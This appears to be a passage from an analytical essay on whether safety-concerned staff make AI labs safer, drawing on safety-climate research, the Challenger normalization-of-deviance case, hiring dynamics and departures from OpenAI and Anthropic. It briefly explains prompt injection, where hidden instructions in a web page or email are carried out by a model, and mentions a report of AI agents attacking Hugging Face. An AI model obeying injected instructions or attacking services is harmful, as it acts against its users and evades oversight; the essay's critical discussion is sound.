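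Christian and colleagues give no correlation for conscientiousness averaged over groups. Averaging might strengthen it, as it does the correlation for climate. A group figure would be more useful for judging AI labs, since the question is whether labs with more careful staff are safer. It would still need adjusting for range restriction if labs hire similar people.

### Accidents also change the climate

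Many studies ask workers about the current safety climate at work and count the accidents of the past year. A bad accident can persuade people that their employer neglects safety, so the correlations in these studies may partly reflect the effect of accidents on opinion. In *Safety Climate and Injuries*, Beus, Payne and colleagues separated studies of injuries that happened before the climate was measured from studies of injuries that happened afterwards. A group's safety climate had a correlation of −0.29 with earlier injuries and −0.24 with later ones.

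Only the second figure measures prediction, and it corresponds to about 6 per cent of the variance, well below the 15 per cent in the table. Results also varied widely between workplaces. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation could lie anywhere between −0.65 and 0.18, so in some places a better climate may be associated with slightly more recorded injuries. The link with later injuries was weaker when researchers counted them over longer periods. Beus and colleagues suggest that the climate may change after the survey, or that new technology and procedures may alter the risks. AI labs replace their models and procedures much faster than a steel mill replaces its furnaces, so a survey of lab staff might go out of date quickly.

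Some questionnaires also ask how dangerous the job is. Beus and colleagues object that police work and offshore drilling are dangerous whatever the climate, so an oil rig worker might get a low climate score because of the hazard itself. They rated 29 questionnaires for irrelevant questions like this, which they expected to weaken the correlations. Instead, climate scores were more strongly related to past injuries when the questionnaires contained more of these questions. Part of the apparent effect of a poor climate may therefore be due to hazard, which a survey of AI staff would also have to measure separately.

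### How far personality and climate can be separated

Beus, Dhanani and McCord (2015), in *A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety*, analysed personality and individual perceptions of climate together. Climate accounted for most of the variance in safety-related behaviour that the two explained, but personality accounted for a substantial share that climate did not. This is good evidence for the weak claim, since it suggests that personality is related to how safely workers behave even when they see the climate in much the same way. But people with the same personality behaved differently depending on how they saw the climate, so the study is poor evidence for the strong claim.

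Agreeableness, the tendency to be kind and cooperative, was the most important trait in that analysis, ahead of conscientiousness. Altruism, one component of agreeableness, was also meaningfully related to safe behaviour. Altruism is the closest these studies come to measuring concern about harm, so the finding gives some support to hiring for kindness as well as diligence in labs. The support is limited because cooperative people may also be reluctant to contradict a colleague. Being considerate and being cautious usually call for the same action on a building site, but a lab employee who thinks a model is unsafe may have to disappoint everyone who worked on it.

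Research on unethical choices bears more directly on concern about harm. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010) combined about 30 years of studies of unethical behaviour at work. Unethical choices were related to people's own characteristics (the apples), features of the moral issue they faced (the cases) and their organisations (the barrels). A decision to hide a bad test result could therefore depend on the employee's values, how obvious the likely harm is, and what the company rewards.

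An organisation's safety climate depends partly on the people in it. *How is safety climate formed?* (He, Wang and Payne, 2019) combined 136 studies of what shapes safety climate. The quality of relationships between employees had the strongest association with it, followed by the organisation's general climate and by leadership. The paper also draws on a theory that organisations take on the character of the people they attract, select and keep. Conscientious workers who come together are likely to reinforce each other's safe habits and correct each other's lapses.

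If that theory is right, some of the variance that a meta-analysis attributes to climate may be due to the staff, which is the attribution problem again. We can't tell from the data, because most of the studies measured climate and its supposed causes at the same time, in organisations where a climate already existed. In Christian and colleagues' data, conscientiousness correlated only 0.11 with a person's own view of the climate. That suggests the two are largely separate for individuals, but it is little evidence of whether a careful workforce creates a better climate for everyone.

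### Injuries and major hazards

All of these figures depend on someone reporting the accident. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, because employees fear discipline or do not want to lose a bonus. A company that punishes employees for reporting injuries may therefore have a better injury record than one that encourages reporting. Careful workers may also report more of their injuries, which would make carefulness look less useful than it is.

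Even a complete injury record can be a poor guide to the risk of disaster. In March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid while faulty instruments gave them wrong readings of the level inside. Liquid escaped and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170 others. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined BP's American refineries and reported in 2007 that the company had taken improving personal injury rates as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic leaks.

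A site can have few injuries and still control its major hazards poorly, because injuries and major accidents often have different causes. A worker can prevent many falls and cuts by holding the handrail and wearing gloves. Preventing an explosion depends on working instruments, funded maintenance, and engineers who have foreseen how the equipment might fail. Even a careful operator may overfill a tower if the gauge is faulty.

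The AI harms that most worry people are more like industrial disasters than everyday accidents. They would be rare, they could result from a technical fault that no single employee had noticed, and most of the victims would be outside the company. The workers in the studies that Christian and colleagues analysed, by contrast, were mostly protecting themselves and the people beside them. The meta-analysis supports the view that careful people have somewhat fewer everyday accidents, but it gives no figure for how often they prevent disasters.

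## Normalization of deviance, or how careful people come to accept danger

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which an organisation comes to accept a known departure from its safety standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea while studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. She concluded that competent people who followed NASA's rules had made a terrible mistake. Like the staff of an AI lab, they were protecting other people from a rare catastrophe.

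### An investigation that expected misconduct

Each of the shuttle's two booster rockets was a stack of steel segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. On Challenger a joint failed to seal, and hot gas burned through the wall of the booster. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident learned that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had objected the night before to launching in the cold. NASA's Marshall centre was in charge of the boosters. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission concluded that managers there and at Thiokol had known, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous, and had neither told senior officials nor acted promptly.

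Vaughan was looking for a case of misconduct by an organisation not run for profit, and the Challenger accident seemed ideal. Her plan failed in the thirteenth month of her research, when she checked NASA's procedures and found that the three most controversial actions the Commission had identified as rule violations all complied with the rules (Vaughan, 2004, *Theorizing disaster*).

In 1985 NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters because of O-ring damage, which meant that they needed an extra review before launch. The project manager then waived the constraint before flight after flight. At NASA, a waiver was the signed document that allowed an exception once engineers had completed the review. Commissioners misunderstood the word "waive" and were angry because they thought the manager had ignored an order not to fly.

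Another concerned the phrase "acceptable risk". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, was astonished to find it on the booster charts. Vaughan found it on charts for other parts of the shuttle too. NASA knew that an experimental vehicle would always carry some risk, so it required engineers to decide before each launch whether the remaining risk was acceptable and record their decision.

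Vaughan abandoned her hypothesis and reconstructed nearly ten years of decisions about the boosters, using an archive of more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of interview transcripts.

### How the damage became acceptable

According to the Presidential Commission, neither Thiokol nor NASA originally expected hot gas to touch the O-rings at all. When it did, Vaughan found, engineers and managers went through the same five steps, launch after launch. The Commission's records make it possible to follow one round in early 1984:

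1. **Danger signal.** Flight 41-B returned in February with eroded O-rings in two joints. One had a charred patch 0.03 to 0.05 inches deep.
2. **Official acknowledgement.** Thiokol filed a problem report, and Marshall entered the damage in its tracking system.
3. **Review.** Thiokol calculated that hot gas could eat away at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed.
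4. **Official acceptance of the risk.** Marshall recorded that the damage was no reason to hold up future launches. On 30 March NASA's top-level review approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion".
5. **Launch.** Flight 41-C lifted off on 6 April, and came back with another eroded ring.

The erosion on 41-C was a new danger signal, but engineers now had a different standard to compare it with. A ring that has lost 0.05 inches is alarming if the standard is no damage, but looks fairly healthy if the standard allows 0.090 inches. Vaughan found that the first decision to accept a risk set a numerical limit, and that a successful flight turned the limit into a precedent.

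The damage NASA accepted also grew more serious. NASA at first classed the joints as having a backup, because a second O-ring sat behind the first. By late 1982, tests had persuaded Marshall's managers that the second ring might not seal once pressure had bent the joint. NASA reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle, and in March 1983 it waived the requirement for a backup, less than a week before a launch. In January 1985 hot gas got past a first ring and heated the second. That April the gas eroded a second ring, which meant the first had failed. NASA responded with the launch constraint and then the waivers.

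The Commission described this history more harshly than Vaughan did, saying that NASA and Thiokol reacted to each discovery by increasing "the amount of damage considered 'acceptable'".

The warnings look much clearer now than they did then. Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, explains that most flights came back with no booster damage, and that when damage did appear, engineers found a local cause and fixed it. Damage on every flight, or in an obvious pattern, might have shaken their confidence. The Commission's table of earlier flights does show a pattern with temperature. All four flights with joints colder than 65°F had some O-ring damage or sign of heat or leaking gas, compared with 10 of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters were recovered. But gas had also leaked past two O-rings on a flight at 75°F, so cold was not the whole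 explanation.

Feynman compared the repeated launches to Russian roulette, in which a player feels safer after each round he survives. Vaughan replies that NASA relied on engineering analysis as well as luck. It needed the analysis, because the safe flights were very weak evidence of safety. NASA had flown 24 safe missions before it lost Challenger. Even if each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, a run that long would happen about 38 per cent of the time.

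### Production pressure and structural secrecy

NASA had won Congress's support for the shuttle by promising a "space bus" that would largely pay for itself by carrying satellites, so more flights meant more income. Vaughan argues that this production pressure influenced engineers as well as managers, often before they consciously weighed their options. Engineers learn in training to expect tight budgets, trade cost against safety, and respect rules and rank. Nobody had to order them to keep flying, because stopping for months of tests seemed unreasonable unless someone could show that the joint was unsafe.

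One booster manager told Vaughan about spending far more time on parachutes than on O-rings. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive hardware, while the O-rings were "just eroding", with no serious economic consequences.

Vaughan found that the booster team kept every rule, and that doing so made them more confident that their risk assessments were sound. This weakens the case that conscientious staff will prevent disasters. A more conscientious team would have completed the same reviews even more faithfully, and might have trusted the results more.

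Vaughan calls the other obstacle structural secrecy, meaning that division of labour and hierarchy keep warning signs from those who decide, without anyone hiding them. At the lowest level of NASA's pre-launch review, engineers argued for whole days over thick packets of charts. At the top level, the material had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes, and no longer included the contradictory data. Outside safety inspectors were independent, but they visited only occasionally and depended on NASA's engineers to tell them which problems were serious.

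The Commission found similar gaps. In November 1981, an O-ring eroded in flight for the first time. The erosion was the deepest that engineers ever found on a first ring in that type of joint, but nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next launch. Some documents at Marshall and Thiokol still listed the joint as having a backup long after NASA had reclassified it. An official who relied on them would have underestimated the danger even though nobody had lied.

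Structural secrecy does not explain everything. Vaughan points out that when Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, wrote "unacceptable" in a 1977 report, he was describing the option of making "no change" to the joint, and that he later helped carry out changes he had proposed. But in January 1979 Ray also drafted a memo that called Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable". His branch chief signed and sent it, so a plainly worded warning reached the chief engineer responsible for the boosters. The Commission could find no reply.

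### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, 34 people in three places joined a teleconference about the cold forecast for Challenger's launch. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. That was the joint temperature on the coldest earlier flight, when heat had reached a second O-ring. Thiokol's managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled the engineers. The air temperature at liftoff the next morning was 36°F.

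That night the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe, whereas a contractor would normally have to show that it was safe. Vaughan argues that this happened because Thiokol had changed its position. After each earlier incident, the people working on the boosters had recommended accepting the risk and flying. Now Thiokol was recommending against the launch, so it had to justify departing from its own analyses, and it had very little data on flights in the cold.

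When Vaughan put everyone's accounts of the evening together, she recognised the same process that had normalized the erosion. Precedent, production pressure and structural secrecy had led the group to accept another anomaly, the temperature. The argument was heated, but she thinks everyone involved conformed to NASA's usual way of making decisions.

### Good faith and good judgment

Vaughan's account undermines premise 1, that careful people judge danger better. The premise assumes that employees bring their judgment with them to work, but at NASA much of it came from the organisation, which supplied the test results, risk categories and precedents that people used to decide what was dangerous. An engineer acting in good faith in 1984 could therefore measure a damaged ring accurately, compare it with the 0.090-inch limit and still misjudge the danger.

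This is strong evidence that careful staff are not enough, but much weaker evidence that they don't help. Careless engineers might never have measured the erosion, and the shuttle might have failed sooner. The case also gives little support for relying on process instead, because NASA's four-level review was open to all and deliberately adversarial, and it still approved every one of the flights.

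Vaughan concluded that dismissing or moving staff would not prevent another accident, because new people in the same jobs would face the same forces. In 1996 she predicted another accident, and NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

### Were the managers responsible?

Allinson (1998), in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, accuses Vaughan of explaining responsibility away. Vaughan wrote in her book on Challenger that the group was unlikely to have reached any other decision, given its members' cultures. Allinson replies that if culture left people no choice, nobody should have been condemned at Nuremberg. He also objects to the word "mistake" because it makes the decision sound like pressing the wrong button.

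Much of Allinson's evidence that officials made a choice comes from Vaughan's own book. Senior NASA officials had cut safety staff, reduced testing and ignored a warning from the agency's own safety panel that the shuttle was not ready for routine use. He adds that nobody told the astronauts about the O-rings. The choice of contractor also reflected NASA's priorities. According to the Commission, NASA's evaluators ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design and development, though joint second overall, and the selection officials gave most weight to its low cost.

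Allinson is most persuasive on the burden of proof. The shuttle was safe on the ground, so the people who wanted to launch it should have had to show that it would be safe in the air. The engineers could not have proved that it was certain to fail. He also argues that following the rules was no excuse for the middle managers who kept the dispute from their superiors. Senior managers later testified that they would have stopped the launch if they had known about the dispute.

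Vaughan had partly answered the charge a few months before Allinson's review appeared. In her 1998 article she called punishment, ethics training and forced resignation "appropriate strategies", but incomplete, because they leave in place the conditions that produced the decision. So she was not proposing to excuse everyone, but she did not explain how it can be appropriate to punish people for a decision they were unlikely to have made differently.

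A manager may deserve blame for an error that nearly anyone in the job would have made, so blame doesn't show that individual judgment predicts safety. But Allinson's point about the burden of proof bears on prediction too. Another manager with the same charts, schedule and superiors could have asked Thiokol to show that the joint would seal in the cold. Nobody could have shown it, and the launch would have been delayed. If a manager could realistically have done this, individual judgment still mattered at NASA, even on the night before the launch.

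### The engineers who were right

Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who objected most vigorously to the launch, read Vaughan's manuscript before publication. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had reason to be angry, because he and several colleagues had judged the danger correctly and their managers had overruled them. On this reading, the engineers lacked the authority to act on what they saw. Premise 1 would then hold, at least for them, but premise 2, that the judgment of careful people shapes what the organisation does, would fail.

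Vaughan replies that the engineers who opposed the launch had also produced the charts that justified earlier launches. She found that Boisjoly and Ray had both agreed before the teleconference that the boosters were an acceptable risk. The engineers also disagreed with each other that night. Fifteen working engineers took part, and some favoured launching, but the Commission called only the seven opponents to testify. Allinson says that nearly twenty engineers voted unanimously against flying, but Vaughan's count is more reliable because she worked from interviews with all 34 participants.

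Her treatment of Boisjoly's earlier warning is less convincing. In 1985 he wrote a memo predicting "catastrophe" if NASA did not fix the joint. Vaughan notes that "catastrophe" was an official NASA category that covered more than 700 shuttle parts, so colleagues did not read the memo as an alarm. That may explain why they failed to react, but it does not show that Boisjoly meant the word as a formality.

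The two readings fit different periods. From 1981 to 1984 the main failure was probably perception, because engineers and managers examined the damage together and agreed to fly. On the night before the launch, authority mattered more. One engineer told investigators that he should have done everything in his power to stop the launch, but that he was "not of that grade structure". In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) draw a similar lesson, treating Challenger as a limiting case in which the organisation allowed people to dissent but did not let their dissent affect the decision. They argue that dissenters need protected channels, recognised standing and real power to change the outcome.

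### Drift that ends harmlessly

Researchers who study only disasters cannot tell how often drift leads to one. Suppose 100 organisations gradually relax a safety standard and one of them has a catastrophe. Someone who studied only that catastrophe would find that drift came before it, but would miss the 99 organisations that drifted without one.

NASA engineers wrote "acceptable risk" on the charts for components throughout the shuttle, and most of those components never caused a disaster. Relaxing a standard can be sensible, because the original may have been too strict. An engineer who learns from tests that a part tolerates some wear goes through much the same steps as one who is gradually coming to accept a danger. One safeguard is to compare each new anomaly with the original standard as well as the latest one, so that people at least notice how far the standard has moved.

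Vaughan criticised the Commission for hindsight, because its investigators knew the outcome and looked for bad decisions. She instead reconstructed the decisions in order, using what people knew at the time. This protects against misreading the people involved, but it does not supply the missing cases in which drift did no harm. She compared NASA with studies of corporate crime, police misconduct and domestic violence, which also start from cases where harm had occurred.

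She does report that the booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier delayed another launch by two months. This counts against the idea that the outcome was inevitable, because they were the same people, working in the same organisation and under the same pressure.

### Applying the idea to AI labs

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that frontier labs are drifting in a similar way. They studied Challenger, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, and identified four mechanisms that they also see in AI. The table separates the facts they cite from their inferences.

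| Mechanism | Facts about AI | Inference by analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Labs compete commercially, and governments treat AI as a matter of national security | People who urge caution now carry the burden of proof |
| False assurance from past success | Models have passed benchmarks and still behaved in worrying ways that the tests were not designed to detect | Each release without a catastrophe makes stricter standards harder to argue for |
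| Structural secrecy | Safety researchers have resigned and said publicly that products came first | Warnings do not reach the people who decide on releases |
| Erosion of independent oversight | Labs write, apply and enforce their own safety policies | Standards can slip even if everyone acts in good faith |

The facts in the middle column are mostly solid, but they do not establish the inferences beside them. Barkett and colleagues cite four works for the claim about the burden of proof, three of them published between 2014 and 2018, before the current race to release products. None of this is evidence of who has to prove what in a lab's release meetings. Vaughan had that kind of evidence for NASA.

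The resignations are ambiguous too. A researcher who leaves because the leadership heard a warning and rejected it was overruled, as Boisjoly was. Under structural secrecy, the leadership would never have properly heard the warning. "Erosion" also doesn't fit well with oversight that Barkett and colleagues themselves call embryonic. Boeing's regulator had gradually handed over much of its work to Boeing's own employees, but AI companies have never had such a regulator. Barkett and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The attack is evidence that a safeguard failed, but drift would also require that staff had known of the weakness and grown used to it.

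Barkett and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say they have no "smoking gun", and that the resignations and policy changes could equally come from organisations that are learning under difficult conditions. They also say their historical cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. They cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in every industry it covered, including nuclear power, aviation and health care. If drift is that common and disasters are rare, most drift presumably ends without disaster.

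One proposed test is to compare every revision of a lab's safety policy with the events around it. Loosening the rules after a rival releases a model would suggest normalization, while changes that follow new evidence about safety would probably mean the lab is learning. The test is a good idea, but it would be hard to carry out. Labs release models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a rival's launch, and a company can usually find a safety argument for a change it wanted anyway.

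An AI lab could also relax its standards without anyone inside or outside being able to say by how much, because nobody has a numerical limit on how deceptive a model is allowed to be. NASA's engineers, by contrast, could measure erosion in thousandths of an inch and compare it with a design that allowed none.

Kroll and colleagues have better-documented examples of AI failures, though few concern frontier labs. They list six lessons from past disasters that the industry has not learned:

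- Organisations underestimate risks.
- Incentives reward growth over caution.
- Permanent haste eats into safety margins.
- Managers discourage bad news.
- Parts that are safe separately can be dangerous together.
- Designers push responsibility onto users and operators.

Kroll and colleagues describe an American health-care algorithm that used patients' past costs to estimate how ill they were. Because Black patients spend less on care for the same conditions, it underestimated their needs, even though its developers had worried about bias. Another case is an Uber test car that killed a cyclist in 2018 after its software failed to recognise her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver. These cases document real harm from AI systems in use. Kroll and colleagues also write that safety reviewers at AI companies lack the power to veto a release, but they give no example of a frontier lab overruling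 its reviewers. They reject the idea of risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself and want attention on particular systems in use, so their evidence applies only loosely to the catastrophes that worry many lab employees.

Kroll and colleagues describe one defence against drift that technology companies already use. Engineers who keep large internet services running often set an "error budget", the amount of failure allowed in a given period. When a service exceeds its budget, the company delays new features. Executives can usually override the limit, but the engineering culture discourages this and requires a written review afterwards. The budget works because managers agree to the limit before they know which launch it will delay, so the burden of proof stays with whoever wants to go ahead.

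The closest parallel with the O-rings comes from computer security, where the researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes at length. His main concern is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and an AI model that reads the text carries them out. Rehberger argues that companies let unreliable models take consequential actions, find that this usually goes well, and then reduce human oversight because "it worked last time".

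Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all acknowledged weaknesses of this kind, according to the summary in daily.dev's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. There is also a recognised standard to deviate from, which includes isolating the software, giving it as few permissions as possible and having a person approve important actions. It is therefore well documented that companies ship products with known weaknesses. Rehberger infers that their staff have stopped seeing these weaknesses as dangerous, but some may have weighed the risk and decided that the product was worth it.

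Willison wondered in his own post, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused economic harm large enough to make headlines. Past success is even weaker evidence of safety here than it was at NASA. Every shuttle flight tested the seals by exposing the joints to hot gas, whereas an AI agent may have run without incident only because nobody has tried to attack it.

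## Incentives, hiring and departures

Vaughan thought that replacing NASA's staff would not have prevented another accident. The organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider took nearly the opposite view in 1987. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) quotes him as saying that people's attributes are "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior". If Schneider was right, a lab's safety depends heavily on premise 3, that labs can find and keep careful people.

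### How an organisation's staff become alike

In Schneider's attraction-selection-attrition model, people apply to organisations that seem to suit them, organisations hire applicants who resemble existing staff, and recruits who don't fit leave. After enough years the staff are much alike, even if no manager wanted that.

There is fairly good evidence that colleagues resemble each other in personality. *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues) compared about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that personality differed between organisations by more than chance would explain. *A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level* (Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues) studied 6,582 people and found that members of the same occupation were also alike. Machine-learning researchers may therefore resemble each other wherever they work, which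 would make staff a poor guide to differences between labs.

It is harder to show that the cycle makes colleagues alike. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018), in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together?*, point out that earlier studies measured staff at only one point in time, so they could not show staff becoming more alike. Their study followed employees in several waves. Hiring decisions did most to make an organisation's staff alike, while differences in who applied did most to make organisations differ from each other. Staff became alike mainly in how outgoing they were, rather than how conscientious.

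Two smaller studies found little support for other parts of the cycle. *Do People Make the Place?* compared people who had job offers from the same two organisations and found that those who chose one differed from those who chose the other in only one of the needs measured, the need for achievement. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no link between similarity of personality and leaving. Rossetti (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, describes research in which jobs encourage the traits they require, so colleagues may also grow alike after they are hired.

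These studies measured personality, whereas concern about harm is a moral attitude, so an experiment on attitudes to safety is more relevant. In *Recruiting for high reliability*, Thomas, Fruhen and Wee (2023) showed 197 people the web pages of four invented companies. Participants who cared most about workplace safety rated the companies whose pages stressed safety 0.42 points higher, on a five-point scale, than those whose pages stressed business success. Participants who cared least showed no clear preference. A lab that talks about safety may therefore attract more applicants who care about it without putting off the rest. But because the companies were invented, the wording alone produced the effect, so a lab could get the same benefit from promises it did not keep.

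### How the share of concerned staff can rise or fall

The same cycle can push two labs in opposite directions. Concerned people who distrust one lab refuse its offers or resign from it, and some of them go to a rival they trust more. Anthropic began this way in 2021, when a group of former OpenAI employees founded it. These moves change how many concerned people each lab employs, but the number in the whole industry may stay the same.

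In a growing company, hiring can change the share of staff who are concerned about harm far more than resignations do. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees and 30 per cent of them are seriously concerned. Over a year, a fifth of the concerned employees leave, as do a tenth of the others. Of the 870 who remain, 27.6 per cent are concerned. To double in size to 2,000, the lab also hires 1,130 people, a tenth of whom are concerned. The share falls to 17.7 per cent. If departures are counted before hiring, they lowered the share by about 2 percentage points and hiring lowered it by about 10.

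The number of concerned employees has meanwhile risen from 300 to 353, but they are now a much smaller minority of the staff. A spokesman could still truthfully say that more people at the lab care about safety than ever before.

An OpenAI employee wrote in an online discussion that the company had roughly doubled in size every year since he joined, and that its culture was bound to splinter as a result. He said that recruits from Google and Amazon bring their old employers' habits and form "little googletowns and amazontowns". He added that hiring only people who share the founders' beliefs would be much harder, and that for most people a job is just a job.

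He also said that many people who worry about human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who join and care a great deal often become very stressed and leave. Another participant thought the obvious interpretation was that the company had filtered out people with strong views on safety. By the employee's account, this could have happened without anyone intending it, but premise 3 fails either way. One employee's impressions are weak evidence of how common the pattern is, though he had no obvious reason to make his employer look bad.

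### Acting against employees' wishes without a villain

Even a lab that keeps its concerned employees may take risks that they would not choose, partly because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Suppose that developing quickly carries a 5 per cent risk of a catastrophe that destroys everything, including the company, while developing slowly carries a 10 per cent risk of bankruptcy. If the plans would otherwise earn the same, shareholders who considered only money would choose to develop quickly, because their shares would be worthless after either disaster, but almost anyone who counted the lives at stake would choose to develop slowly.

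Salaries and shares give employees some of the same financial interest. Shares usually vest over time, so an employee has to stay for a set period to own them. Anthropic's begin to vest after six months, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Leaving therefore costs an employee the most just before a vesting date and less afterwards, so this kind of pay may delay resignations more than it prevents them. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked at their companies for years and had presumably received their shares.

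Money may also affect what employees believe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, argued that the majority and "the incentives that the people are under" determine which views seem reasonable inside a company. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that he was not surprised companies had concluded that humanity would benefit if they won the race. This is hard to test because a sincere belief and a convenient one can look the same from outside. The Anthropic employees who turned down Meta's offers already held shares in a company whose value was rising fast, so their refusals are not clear evidence that they resisted the influence of money.

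Hiring can filter out people who worry about extinction even if no interviewer asks about it. An interviewer looking for "culture fit" may prefer applicants who seem enthusiastic about the product, which will rule out some of the worried ones. Dividing information among teams, an example of Vaughan's structural secrecy, has a similar effect on existing staff. If only a small safety team sees the alarming test results, the rest of the staff won't know there is anything to object to.

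Employees who agree that a release is dangerous can still stay silent because they fear acting alone. Suppose 100 engineers would all refuse to work on the release if the others did too, but each expects that refusing alone would mean losing their job and changing nothing. All 100 may then do the work, and each may take the others' silence as approval.

Even without these pressures, employees can support continued development if they believe that a rival would do worse. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI models, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Employees who share this fear do not want their company to stop, even if they think the technology could kill everyone, because they think the danger would be greater if their own lab slowed down.

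The belief that one's own lab is the most responsible is the most serious problem with relying on concerned staff, because hiring more of them does not remove it, and those who fear AI most may find it the most persuasive. The belief may be correct at one lab, but if the employees of four competing labs each hold it, at least three groups are mistaken.

### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI announced its superalignment team and publicly pledged 20 per cent of its computing resources to the work, according to Lawfare. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024. Kokotajlo and another researcher, William Saunders, had left earlier that year. Fortune (2024) also mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the company had reportedly fired for leaking information.

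Leike explained his departure publicly, writing that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point", as Fortune (2024) reported, and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also said that his team had been "struggling for compute". That complaint is more informative than the remark about products because OpenAI had promised a stated amount of compute, so the complaint could be checked against usage records.

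Kokotajlo told Goldman that by August only about 16 people remained of the roughly 30 at OpenAI who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most economically valuable work). He described the departures as "people sort of individually giving up". OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". Kokotajlo is a critic who had already left the company, and his count does not include any new people OpenAI may have hired for similar work.

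OpenAI co-founder John Schulman took over Leike's responsibilities, but he had also left by late August. Some remaining members of the dissolved superalignment team moved to other teams, where they could work on similar projects. The company also set up a safety and security committee and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board. These changes to oversight may have strengthened governance, but a committee that reviews decisions does not replace a research team, and the researchers who moved may have less influence over computing resources.

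After leaving OpenAI, Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic and Sutskever founded his own company, according to Fortune (2024), so all three stayed in the industry. Whether their moves made the world safer depends on where another careful person does the most good. If the first few concerned people at a lab matter most, as the discussion of Shlegeris's essay suggested, moving them from a less cautious lab to a more cautious one could increase the total risk.

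The employee who described OpenAI's growth thought most people who left over extinction risk did so because they felt sidelined or unhappy. He knew of only one person, Aschenbrenner, who had arguably lost a job for acting on such beliefs, and he called that case complicated. So the 2024 departures fit the attrition step of Schneider's model.

### What OpenAI's exit agreements concealed

A resignation reveals little about a lab if the person leaving cannot speak. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing employees. In a passage Willison quotes, she wrote that it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

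Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a statement in which he admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision for doing so, but said that he "did not know this was happening". Gizmodo reported that leaked documents then showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the terms. That casts doubt on his account, though a chief executive may sign a document without reading it closely. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and would release them from their promises not to criticise the company.

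The threat could deter people from speaking even if OpenAI never carried it out, because they could not know that when deciding whether to speak. The silence of people who left before May 2024 is therefore not evidence that they were content. The public complaints are not representative either, because they come from people who were angry or rich enough to risk the money.

### A resignation from Anthropic in 2026

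Premise 3 looks strongest at Anthropic, so resignations there are a harder test. Benton left its safety team to campaign for holding AI companies to account. Jacob Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have begun to vest. He told Mills that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He gave up money by leaving, though he still had a financial interest in OpenAI through his shares there.

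Coxon wrote that people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his view that "neither company is acting responsibly". If he was right, staff at the two labs differed a good deal in how concerned they were, but both labs still raced, which would count against the strong claim. This is one person's judgment, though, and Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, although he worried that it would do so later.

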